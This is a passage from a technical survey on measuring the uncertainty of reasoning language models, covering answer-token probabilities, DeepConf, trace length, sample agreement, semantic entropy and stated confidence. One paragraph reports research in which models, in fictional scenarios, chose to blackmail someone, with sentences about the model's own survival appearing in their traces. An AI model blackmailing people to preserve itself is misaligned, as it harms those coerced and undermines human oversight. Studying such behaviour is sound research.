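Welch and colleagues call the cause implicit answer conditioning. The reasoning trace converges on a conclusion before the model writes its answer, which makes the answer's tokens easy to predict from the text just before them. In one of their examples, a model answers 3 inches when the correct length is 2. The probability of the wrong answer rises sharply as the trace converges on it, and ends higher than when the model answered without reasoning.

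To test this explanation, they replaced each mention of the model's eventual answer in the reasoning traces with a mask, then recomputed the probability of the same answer. Since the answers didn't change, accuracy didn't either, so any difference in the ratio had to come from the scores. As a control, they masked the same number of randomly chosen tokens instead. Besides MathVista, they used OK-VQA, whose questions about photographs require general knowledge and have short free-form answers.

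| Ratio for the answer's probability, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | OK-VQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| With the full trace | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| With mentions of the answer masked | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| With random tokens masked | 0.210 | −0.032 |

On OK-VQA, hiding the answer restored nearly all of the lost ranking ability, while random masking restored little. This is good evidence that mentions of the answer inflate the score there. But OK-VQA is a favourable case for the test because the model's traces on it average only 49 tokens, so a trace may be little more than a description of the picture followed by the answer.

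The result is much weaker on MathVista, where masking the answer recovered only about a fifth of the loss. A mathematical trace can determine its answer without stating it, as when it ends with "3 + 6 =". Masking can also remove numbers that the working needs, which may be why random masking made the ranking worse. The MathVista figures are therefore compatible with implicit answer conditioning, but they don't show how much of the decline it causes.

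Welch and colleagues found that longer traces went with lower confidence, which ruled out the simpler explanation that length alone inflates confidence. They also had the model reason about and answer the same 200 MathVista questions several times within one conversation, with its earlier answers still in context. After the first round, the log-probability of the answer rose almost to zero (near certainty) without a matching gain in accuracy.

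### Whether better accuracy justifies the higher score

Reasoning makes models more accurate, so perhaps they should be more confident afterwards. If accuracy rises from 64% to 80%, a calibrated confidence score should rise by 16 points on average.

Welch and colleagues tracked the probability of the final answer through the Instruct model's traces on MathVista. That probability rose at a nearly identical rate for right and wrong answers, so the added confidence doesn't help a reader tell them apart. If the rise reflected better reasoning, it should have been larger for right answers.

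Adding the same amount to every score leaves their order unchanged, though, so an equal rise can't by itself explain why the ranking got worse. The ranking gets worse when scores rise by different amounts for reasons unrelated to correctness. One such reason seems to be how often a trace mentions its answer. Answers with more mentions tended to have higher probabilities on all four sets of questions, even among wrong answers alone.

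Better accuracy could also make ranking harder. If reasoning corrects the mistakes that used to have low scores, the remaining mistakes are those that were always hard to spot. This may explain part of the decline on MathVista. It is a poor explanation for OK-VQA, where the Instruct and Thinking models were equally accurate (55.9% and 56.0%) and the ratio for mean token entropy still fell from 0.510 to 0.065.

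In the cleanest test of the objection, *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) gave seven text-only models, all released before 2025, more than 15,000 questions in 57 subjects. Each model answered every question twice, once directly and once after reasoning step by step. With reasoning, the average probability of the chosen option rose in all seven models, and it rose more when that option was wrong.

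Fu and colleagues then kept only the questions on which a model chose the same option with and without reasoning. Accuracy on these questions is the same either way, because the answers are identical. But the ECE still rose with reasoning in all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o. The fact that reasoning confirmed an answer doesn't justify the added confidence, because the scores matched accuracy less well after reasoning.

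Across all the questions, the objection holds for two of the seven models. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.13 to 0.11 for GPT-4o and from 0.21 to 0.18 for GPT-4o-mini, but rose for the five smaller open-weight models. Accuracy can therefore improve enough to narrow the gap between it and inflated confidence. Average confidence is then less misleading, but it still doesn't show which answers to doubt.

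### Exceptions

The decline in Welch and colleagues' results is not uniform. On MMMU-Pro, a set of expert-level questions that the model has to read from an image, the ratio for mean token entropy fell only from 0.479 in the Instruct model to 0.403 in the Thinking model. The ratio for average log-probability over ten runs rose from 0.447 to 0.556. Agreement across samples also improved, from a nearly useless 0.107 to 0.455, but still did worse than average log-probability.

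Agreement also works poorly when the task is to recognize cat and dog breeds from photographs. Its ratio fell from 0.525 in the Instruct model to 0.223 in the Thinking model. Reasoning didn't help with this task, and accuracy slipped from 79% to 77%. The scores from the answer's tokens fell even further, and the ratio for mean token entropy dropped from 0.735 to 0.086. Asking the Thinking model "yes or no" about its answer gave the best ranking, with a ratio of 0.538.

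In *When Thinking Hurts*, Singal (2026) found that the entropy of a model's final answer can stop distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones after reasoning, though this did not happen in every model. Singal gave the same two Qwen models 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether a particular object appears in a photograph. Among the "yes" answers, entropy separated correct ones from those that reported an absent object with an AUROC of 0.899 for the Instruct model and 0.492, or chance, for the Thinking model.

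These figures rest on few errors, 51 for the Instruct model and 34 for the Thinking model, so the 0.492 could easily be off by 0.1 in either direction. A gap of 0.4 is still too large to be due to chance. The two models' answers also don't cover the same questions, because the Thinking model gave no clear answer to 22% of the questions.

The collapse did not occur in every model or on every task. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, a reasoning model from another developer, wrote a trace for almost every question and still had an AUROC of 0.716. On HallusionBench, a harder set that includes visual illusions and edited images, the Qwen Thinking model scored 0.662 and the Instruct model 0.627. Singal suggests that the outcome depends on how developers trained the model, and that on hard questions a trace may end without fully settling the answer. The second suggestion would also fit the MMMU-Pro results.

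All of Singal's models ran at temperature 0. Whether random sampling would change the result remains untested.

### How far the results carry over to text

The sum over traces applies to any model that reasons before it answers, but Welch and colleagues expect images to make the problem worse. If the trace describes an unclear image in definite words, the answer can follow from that description and show no sign that the image was unclear.

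Inflated confidence plainly occurs in text-only models too, as the results from Fu and colleagues and from Ma and colleagues show.

The evidence is more mixed on whether the final answer's probability ranks right answers above wrong ones. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested models on text questions about facts and expert subjects. In four models that answered without reasoning, the probability of the answer token, after temperature scaling, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80, better than the models' stated confidence. In reasoning models, stated confidence did better in four of the seven combinations of model and question set where Kumaran could compare the two. In the typical combination, whether the answer was right accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the token probabilities.

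In *TrAC*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) got a better result on mathematics. They took finished traces from reasoning models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, added the words "The final answer is", and had the model complete the sentence. The probability of this new answer ranked the original responses with an AUROC of 0.726. Scoring the original answer after the same trace gave 0.756. Agreement across eight full samples did better, at 0.878, but the answer's probability was still informative. However, Yu and colleagues fitted the weights for both probability scores to marked answers, which someone reading a raw percentage can't do.

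Their experiment also shows that traces don't always fix the answer as firmly as in the A/B example. If every trace made its own answer 99% likely, the model would almost always repeat that answer when asked to complete the sentence. It did so after 87.6% of the correct traces but only 24.7% of the incorrect ones. Many of the incorrect traces evidently left the answer uncertain, and a confidence score could reflect that uncertainty.

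Small differences near 100% may also be informative. Fu and colleagues describe a case in which a model reasoned coherently to a wrong answer and gave it a probability of 94%, when correct reasoning typically produced more than 99%. Someone who sees "94%" will probably trust the answer, although the score was low for that model.

The overconfidence therefore carries over from vision to text, but the near-total loss of ranking ability on MathVista doesn't do so reliably. None of these text studies reports how well the answer's probability ranked responses before and after reasoning in the same model, so the size of the loss in text is unclear.

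### When the score stops being informative

Reading the probability a little earlier might avoid the problem. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, did this with the reasoning model Gemini Flash 3, because its answer logits saturate once it has written the answer. They cut each trace at 90% of its length and asked for an answer there. Accuracy did not differ significantly from accuracy after the full trace. The difference between the logits of the two possible answers still helped to predict which answers were right, even among images of similar difficulty.

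That experiment used simple questions about images, and an early reading may work less well on text. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut the traces of three text-based reasoning models after every sentence and measured the model's confidence in an answer at each point. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence and then stayed high. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest. The jump came about halfway through the trace on average, though in Gemma 4 it often came within the first quarter, so a reading taken 90% of the way through would come long after it.

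Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which reasoning raised the model's confidence by at least 0.5, which guaranteed a rise but not a sudden one. They also found that the text after the jump had little effect on the answer. When they altered a fifth of the numbers after the jump in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition mathematics, 95% of the answers stayed the same. When they altered a fifth of the numbers before the jump and had the model answer at the jump, only 61% stayed the same.

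A jump in confidence also doesn't show that the model has found the right answer. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) reports that on school mathematics, the average entropy of a Qwen 2.5 model's tokens fell similarly in correct and incorrect traces. The averages differed in some sections of the trace, but measuring only at the end would miss this.

Reasoning can improve a model's stated confidence. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning versions on six sets of questions. The reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Yoon and colleagues attribute the gain to traces in which the model tries other approaches and backtracks. A confidence score written after such a trace can take the abandoned approaches into account, but the probability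 of the final answer's tokens may show only that the answer fits the conclusion just before it.

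## How to measure uncertainty across the reasoning

The probability of the final answer doesn't capture uncertainty that arose earlier in the trace or that appears only when another run goes a different way. The compute needed to measure either kind varies widely. The model already computes token probabilities along a single trace when it produces the answer. Rerunning the model multiplies the compute by the number of runs, and restarting it from every sentence of a long trace can take thousands of continuations.

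### Token confidence within one trace

DeepConf, a well-known way to condense a trace's token probabilities into one score, comes from *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It starts from a figure called token confidence, computed at each position $i$ from the $k$ most likely next tokens:

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln P_i(j).$$

Here $P_i(j)$ is the probability of the $j$-th most likely token. The result isn't a probability, and it rises as the runners-up become less likely. With $k = 3$, the probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 for the three Australian cities give a token confidence of 2.14. A nearly even split of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 gives 1.12.

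Averaging confidence over the whole trace can obscure a stretch where confidence is low. DeepConf therefore averages token confidence over a sliding window, typically of 2,048 tokens, and scores the trace by its lowest window. Variants use the worst tenth of the windows, or only the last 2,048 tokens. The user runs the model many times on one question, discards the traces with low scores and takes a vote among the rest. An online version completes 16 traces to set a threshold, then stops any later trace as soon as the confidence in its current window falls below that threshold.

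On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition, a single run of gpt-oss-120b was right 91.8% of the time. A plain vote among 512 runs was right 97.0% of the time, and a vote among only the tenth of runs with the most confident endings was right 99.9% of the time. The difference between the two votes is less than one problem. On another competition, HMMT 2025, keeping only the runs with the most confident endings lowered the same model's accuracy from 92.9% to 88.9%, but raised a smaller DeepSeek model's accuracy from 69.6% to 83.9%.

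Low token confidence, or high token entropy, can also mark places where the trace might have branched. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) runs the model once, finds the tokens where it was least confident and samples new continuations from there. But many of these tokens affect only the wording, such as whether a sentence starts with "So", "Then" or "Now".

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) compared entropy with changes in the model's chance of answering correctly, measured directly as the share of 16 continuations from each line break that reached the right answer. In one trace, changes in that share added up to 0.44 at the ten branch points with the highest entropy, and to 1.56 at the ten points where the model's provisional answer shifted most. Six of the ten high-entropy points were in a stretch from which every continuation reached the right answer.

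The whole entropy curve may be more useful than its peaks. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* reports that the profile of uncertainty along a reasoning trace strongly predicted whether answers to math and logic problems were correct.

### Trace length

The number of tokens in a trace is an even simpler signal. Users can often see it even when a service hides the trace, because the service bills for reasoning tokens. Wrong answers tend to follow longer traces, perhaps because models reason longer on hard questions and get them wrong more often.

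How well length measures uncertainty depends heavily on the kind of question. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested it on eight open-weight models. Length had an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.97 on mathematics problems with free-form answers, but only between 0.52 and 0.80 on multiple-choice questions. In every model, the AUROC was 0.08 to 0.22 lower on the other question sets than on the main set of mathematics problems.

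The relationship between trace length and accuracy can also reverse. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) found that most models did slightly better when they wrote more. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 on the quarter of cases with its shortest traces and 0.58 on the quarter with its longest. A 6,000-token trace is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long that model's traces usually are for right and wrong answers to similar questions.

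### Whether token confidence is mostly length

If wrong answers tend to have long traces, any score that falls as traces get longer will appear to detect mistakes. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) tests whether this explains DeepConf's score. It uses 8,000 traces from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, 16 for each of 200 competition problems from MATH500 and 300 school problems from GSM8K.

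Mallappa compared right and wrong traces only within the same problem, so that a score couldn't separate them just by being lower on hard problems. That left 31 usable problems from MATH500 and 96 from GSM8K. To control for length, Mallappa fitted a line predicting the score from the logarithm of trace length, with both measured relative to the problem's average. The length-removed AUROC uses only the part of the score that this line doesn't predict.

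| AUROC within a problem | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking traces from shortest to longest | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf's lowest window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| DeepConf's lowest window, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |
| Rapid fluctuation in token confidence, length removed | 0.554 | 0.549 |

Once the effect of trace length was removed, DeepConf's score was no better than chance. Much of the dependence on length comes from scoring each trace by its lowest-confidence window. Token confidence drifts slowly, so even an average over 2,048 tokens varies along the trace, and a longer trace gives that average more chances to reach a low point. As individual MATH500 traces grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the confidence of their lowest window fell by 0.74. When Mallappa shuffled the confidence values within those traces, which removes the drift but keeps the values, it fell by only 0.15.

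The remaining signal was weak. Token confidence fluctuated slightly more between tokens in wrong traces, but the 95% interval on GSM8K ran from 0.494 to 0.599. Combining this measure with trace length did no better than using length alone. Stopping low-confidence traces early did not help either. With half the compute of 16 full traces, running fewer full traces gave 90.0% accuracy on MATH500, compared with 88.4% for the best stopping rule.

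The audit covers one small model and two fairly easy problem sets, so its results may not hold for the larger models and harder competitions where DeepConf improved accuracy. Removing the effect of length may also remove some real evidence of doubt, if a model writes more when it is unsure. But on these problems, counting the tokens was at least as useful as reading their probabilities.

Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *U-Space*. They tested three larger reasoning models, including Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, on 4,000 questions about mathematics, expert subjects and general knowledge. To control for length, they sorted the responses into ten groups by token count and computed the AUROC within each group. The AUROC of length itself fell from 0.686 to 0.524, as expected, but DeepConf's fell only from 0.678 to 0.660, and that of average token entropy from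 0.673 to 0.658.

The difference may lie in what the two studies compared. Braun and colleagues scored one response per question at a time, so every right answer in a comparison belonged to a different question from the wrong one. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows why this matters by splitting the usual AUROC in two:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \lambda\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{between}}.$$

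Here $\lambda$ is the share of right-wrong pairs in which both answers belong to the same question. With one response per question, $\lambda$ is 0, and a high AUROC may mean only that the score is lower on hard questions. Bulut reconstructed a published method that uses the first four tokens of a trace to predict whether the trace will succeed. The reconstruction had an AUROC of 0.849 across problems but 0.496, about chance, within them.

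Token confidence may therefore reflect how hard a question is for the model without reflecting an error in a particular trace. A warning that the question is hard can still help someone who has a single answer, but it is much less help in choosing between two traces on the same question.

People with access to the model's internal activations can also use U-Lens, which Braun and colleagues developed. It measures how closely the model's internal state at the end of its reasoning aligns with directions for words of doubt, as opposed to words of certainty, and multiplies the result by the average token entropy. After length matching, U-Lens had an AUROC of 0.693, the highest of the 13 methods Braun and colleagues compared.

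### Agreement and semantic entropy

Running the whole question again tests directly whether the model would reach the same answer by another route. If $K$ runs give the answers $a_1, \dots, a_K$ and $\hat{a}$ is the most common one, agreement across samples is

$$\mathrm{Agreement} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat{a}].$$

The bracketed term counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Semantic entropy also takes account of how the other answers are spread. It groups answers with the same meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. In the simplest version, $p_g$ is the share of runs in group $g$:

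$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_{g} p_g \ln p_g.$$

Suppose eight runs work out when a train arrives. Three give "4:30 pm", two "half past four", one "16:30" and two "5:30 pm". Six of the eight mean the same time, so agreement is 0.75 and the semantic entropy is

$$-0.75\ln 0.75 - 0.25\ln 0.25 = 0.56.$$

Treating each wording as a separate answer would give an agreement of 0.375 and an entropy of 1.32, which greatly exaggerates the uncertainty. If the two dissenting runs had given two different times, agreement would still be 0.75, but semantic entropy would rise to 0.74. Semantic entropy is zero when all the answers mean the same thing.

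Grouping answers that are times or numbers takes a few lines of code. Grouping sentences usually takes a second model to judge whether two answers are equivalent, and that model can make mistakes. Results from a small number of runs are also unreliable. If a model has a 75% chance of giving a certain answer on each run, it will give that answer in all five of five runs about a quarter of the time, so five matching answers don't show that the model nearly always gives that answer.

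In Althoubi's experiments, entropy over eight sampled answers had an average AUROC between 0.83 and 0.88 in every model. The AUROC for entropy over the tokens of a single answer varied far more, from 0.39 to 0.80 within one model depending on the question set. Welch and colleagues similarly found that agreement across samples often remained reliable after reasoning when scores from the answer's tokens did not.

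Lucky guesses limit how high these figures can go on multiple-choice questions, because nothing in the model's output separates a lucky guess from an unlucky one. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, Althoubi calculates that no signal based on the output could have exceeded an AUROC of 0.735 for Gemma 3 12B. Agreement reached 0.605, which looks less poor when compared with that limit instead of a perfect score of 1.

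### How many runs it takes

Each extra run of a reasoning model requires generating another full trace. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (March 2026), Del, Kängsepp and colleagues measured how much extra runs improve uncertainty estimates. They tested three open-weight reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B) on 17 tasks. They collected ten runs per question and repeatedly drew smaller sets from these to see how well each uncertainty signal would work with fewer runs.

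Each run also ended with a stated confidence. Del and colleagues averaged this figure over the runs that gave the most common answer, then combined it with agreement:

$$\mathrm{Combined} = w \cdot \mathrm{Agreement} + (1-w)\cdot \mathrm{Stated}, \qquad w = 0.5.$$

| AUROC | Mathematics | Other science and technical subjects | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 run | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
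| Stated confidence, 2 runs | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Stated confidence, 8 runs | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, 2 runs | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement, 5 runs | 0.761 | 0.732 | 0.693 |
| Agreement, 8 runs | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined, 2 runs | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined, 5 runs | 0.868 | 0.815 | 0.764 |
| Combined, 8 runs | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

The combination did better with two runs than either signal alone did with eight. Compared with a single stated confidence, it gained 0.129 in mathematics and 0.064 in each of the other two areas. The weight $w$ hardly mattered as long as both signals were included.

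Much of the average gain in mathematics comes from one small task, though. The 60 AIME problems count for a third of the average, and the AUROC on them rose by 0.231, from 0.664 to 0.895. On the two mathematics tasks with more than 1,000 questions each, it rose by 0.068 and 0.090, much closer to the gains elsewhere.

Agreement between two runs can take only two values, so most answers are tied. The stated confidence figures help to break those ties. Del and colleagues also found that agreement and stated confidence were least correlated when there were few runs, which is when combining them helped most.

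A signal that ranks answers well may still do little to improve a vote. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) describes an earlier method, CISC, that weights each run's vote by the model's confidence in it and matched or beat plain voting with fewer runs. Althoubi tried seven ways of using confidence in a vote among eight runs, across eight models and five question sets. None of the 280 combinations significantly beat a plain vote. The weighted vote gave the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time, and was right in 56% of the cases where they differed. Althoubi didn't test methods like DeepConf, which discards traces before the vote.

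### Resampling from a chosen step

Measuring agreement across whole runs can show that the model could have answered differently, but not where its reasoning could have gone differently. To find those points, researchers can keep a trace up to a chosen sentence, delete the rest, and have the model continue from there many times. Repeating this from successive sentences shows how the probability of each answer changed over the trace.

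Macar and colleagues use this to measure the importance of a sentence. They compare the answers from runs that keep the sentence with those from runs in which the model writes something different in its place. If $p(a)$ is the share of runs ending in answer $a$ with the sentence and $p'(a)$ is the share without it, the importance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

$$\mathrm{Importance} = \sum_a p'(a)\,\ln\frac{p'(a)}{p(a)}.$$

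Suppose 90% of continuations answer A and 10% answer B when the sentence is included, but they split evenly when it is removed. The sentence's importance is then $0.5\ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51$. It would be zero if the split stayed at 90 to 10 without the sentence.

Deleting a sentence may have little effect because the model writes the same idea a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore also resample until the idea stays out of the trace, and count the attempts this takes. They applied the method to fictional scenarios in which models blackmail someone. Removing sentences about the model's own survival hardly changed how often it chose blackmail, even though they sound like the motive. Sentences that set out a plan had much more influence. Judging which sentence was decisive by reading the trace can therefore mislead.

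A trace may also have no single decisive sentence. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model hints that favoured wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They then copied the resulting traces, sentence by sentence, into prompts without the hint. As they added more of a trace, the share of continuations that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually.

These experiments take a lot of compute because they require 100 continuations from each sentence. To reduce this in a study of hiring decisions, Macar and colleagues collected 500 traces per case, resampled only once from each sentence, and averaged over sentences with similar content. This gives the typical effect of a kind of statement, such as "this candidate is overqualified", but little information about any single trace.

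Interrupting a reasoning trace is a way to search it with less computation. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* adds "So the final answer is" at successive line breaks, reads the probabilities of the first answer token, and looks for the largest change between neighbouring points. This takes about ten tokens per point. The paper tested three measures of how the model's provisional answer shifts, on four models and two question sets. In all eight combinations, one of the three came closest to the curve from full continuations, ahead of entropy.

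Limiting the length of continuations can create false turning points. If each continuation can have only 1,024 tokens, those that start early in the trace fail because the remaining work doesn't fit, while those that start later succeed. The jump in success rate looks like a breakthrough in the reasoning. Bulut controlled for this by comparing continuations with fresh starts that could use the same total number of tokens. Only one of 178 combinations of problem and model still showed a point where the trace gave an advantage over a fresh start. The models were small, but the control applies to any experiment of this kind.

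### Consistent errors

Resampling can't reveal a mistake that the model makes on every run. Tan and colleagues called such mistakes self-consistent errors. Althoubi reports that in their study, semantic entropy detected these errors with an AUROC of only 0.46, compared with 0.88 for errors that varied between runs.

On hard questions, a model's runs can often agree on a wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from GPT-4.1 models, with 50 runs per question. On most GPQA Diamond questions, at least 80% of the runs of GPT-4.1, a 2025 model that isn't a reasoning model, gave the same answer, and 48% of those shared answers were wrong. In a smaller check on 48 of the questions, Claude Opus 4.7 reached the same level of agreement on 88% of them, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Ding notes that a few questions may have faulty answer keys.

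Reasoning reduces the number of errors but makes the remaining ones more alike. Althoubi ran the same Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, so that nothing else differed, and measured how often two wrong answers to a question coincide. If $n$ runs are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, that chance is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

For example, if five runs are wrong and four of them give the same answer, $C$ is $(4 \times 3)/(5 \times 4) = 0.6$.

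| Chance that two wrong answers coincide | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME (harder competition) | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC (competition) | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

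The figure rose in all ten comparisons. A model that reasons gets fewer questions wrong, and those it does get wrong are harder, which alone could explain a rise. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on questions where both modes made at least two errors, and the figure still rose in all nine cases with enough data. The share of questions on which fewer than half the runs were right fell from 37% to 14%. Readers of a reasoning model's answers will see fewer mistakes, but checking whether runs agree will catch a smaller share of them.

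Asking a different company's model is a limited check, because both models can make the same mistake. Ding found 15 questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong. They chose the same wrong option on ten of these, compared with about five expected by chance. The models may share training data and misconceptions, or the questions may be flawed.

### What else agreement leaves out

Agreement compares only the answers, not the reasoning behind them. In the shopping problem from earlier, a run with the right prices and a run with two wrong ones would agree on the total. Catching this requires comparing the steps as well, although differences between them are often harmless. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives an arithmetic example in which one correct trace works in apples per child from the start and another breaks the problem down differently.

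Even matching steps don't prove that the model relied on them. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measured how far a model's answer depends on parts of the reasoning trace that don't logically support it. Greater dependence was associated with greater uncertainty in the model's predictions, but only weakly or inconsistently with whether the answer was right.

Agreement also depends on the model's temperature setting. A higher temperature makes the answers vary more, as it did with the Australian cities, so a figure like "87% agreement" can be compared only with figures measured at the same temperature.

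Changing the prompt can also change the answer. Ding reordered the options in 48 GPQA questions and reran the GPT-4.1 models. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer across the orders on only 35% of the questions. Fifty runs with the options in one order can agree closely because of where the favoured answer sits in the list.

### Choosing a method

Two runs are a sensible start with a hosted model that shows only its answers. The user can ask for a confidence figure each time and average it with the agreement between the answers. In Del and colleagues' study, quadrupling the runs from two to eight raised the combined AUROC by 0.042 in mathematics and by about 0.02 elsewhere. Someone who wants more runs can stop once a clear consensus forms. In Ding's simulation, this used 60% fewer samples than running all 50, with no more errors.

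Extra runs are probably more informative if they differ in something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the wording of the question or the order of the options, because identical reruns repeat any effect of the prompt's wording.

People who run an open-weight model can record the average token entropy of a trace with almost no extra computation. They should compare it with trace length on their own questions before relying on it. If they want to choose between several traces on one question, they should make that comparison within each question, because a signal that only ranks questions by difficulty won't help. To find the part of a trace that needs checking, they can resample from a step, and interrupting the trace for provisional answers can narrow the search first.

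If a consistent mistake would have serious consequences, money is better spent on a check outside the model, such as running the code, redoing the calculation or opening the cited source.

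## What a model reports when asked how confident it is

A user can ask for a confidence figure by adding one line to the prompt, even when the service hides the model's token probabilities. But the model generates the figure like any other text, so the figure depends on how and when the user asks and on what the model has already written.

### Ways of asking

Yoon and colleagues had models reason to an answer, assess their confidence in it, and then choose one of ten labelled classes, from "Almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). In other versions, the researchers asked for the label without its range, or for a plain probability such as 0.95. The table gives the results for three reasoning models on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

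| Reasoning model | Measure | Label with range | Label alone | Plain probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen | ECE | 0.042 | 0.059 | 0.184 |
| | AUROC | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.806 |
| GLM-Z1 | ECE | 0.029 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| | AUROC | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.832 |
| EXAONE-Deep | ECE | 0.104 | 0.108 | 0.133 |
| | AUROC | 0.763 | 0.805 | 0.841 |

Yoon and colleagues advise against the plain probability because it raises the calibration error. But it gave all three models their highest AUROC, both here and on a second set of factual questions. Labelled classes are therefore the better choice for taking the figure at face value, while a plain probability may be better for deciding which answers to check first, perhaps because it can take more than ten values and so produces fewer ties.

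A plain number can also be useless as a measure of confidence. When Kumaran asked Gemma 4 31B to state its confidence on MMLU-Pro questions as a whole number from 0 to 100, more than 98% of its replies were 100.

In Yoon and colleagues' tests, asking for confidence in a second turn, rather than with the answer, lowered the AUROC for three of the four non-reasoning models. Qwen2.5-32B's AUROC on TriviaQA fell from 0.769 to 0.714. Asking for four candidate answers, each with its own confidence, raised the AUROC for three of the four models on TriviaQA but worsened the ECE for all four.

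Another option is to give the question, the finished trace and the answer to a new session and ask for a confidence in that answer, as Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. In one example, a model was asked for the year in which the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a piece from Richard Serra. It answered 1961 with 75% confidence, but the correct year was 1969. A second pass, with instructions to look for flaws, found that the trace relied on guesses from biographical details and lowered the confidence to 20%.

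Mei and colleagues tried three prompts for the second reader on three difficult question sets. A neutral request slightly increased the average ECE. Asking for flaws reduced it, especially on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. Asking for flaws made o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 better calibrated but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident.

Asking for flaws may just lower every confidence score, which improves the ECE of any overconfident model without helping to find its mistakes. This would fit the result on StrategyQA, where the models were more accurate and the harshest prompt slightly worsened calibration. Mei and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would have shown whether the second reader ranked answers any better.

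### Hard questions and easy ones

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. Five were reasoning models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and six were ordinary chat models. The researchers registered their analysis plan before running the tests, which made it harder to select favourable results afterwards. On multiple-choice questions, each model gave a probability for every option, and its confidence score was the probability for the option it favoured.

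Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. The nine-point gap combines errors in opposite directions. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where they were right only 58.6% of the time. On science trivia and school reading comprehension, which were easy for them, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

These sets differ in much more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built another, LifeEval, in which they could vary difficulty alone. The model learns a person's sex and that the person has reached a certain age. It then guesses the age at death and gives the probability that this guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables provide the actual probability. For a person of sex $s$ who has reached age $a$, a guess of $k$ years with a margin of $r$ is right with probability

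$$p(k, r \mid a, s) = \Pr(k - r \le Y \le k + r \mid Y \ge a,\, s),$$

where $Y$ is the age at death. With a margin of one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. With a margin of twenty years, confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%.

Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect when it occurs in people. It appears whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. Suppose a model's accuracy and confidence both average 70%, but its confidence changes only half as much as its accuracy as difficulty varies. It will report 55% confidence on questions it gets right 40% of the time, and 80% on questions it gets right 90% of the time. Lowering all of its confidence scores by the same amount would reduce its overconfidence on hard questions but worsen its underconfidence on easy ones.

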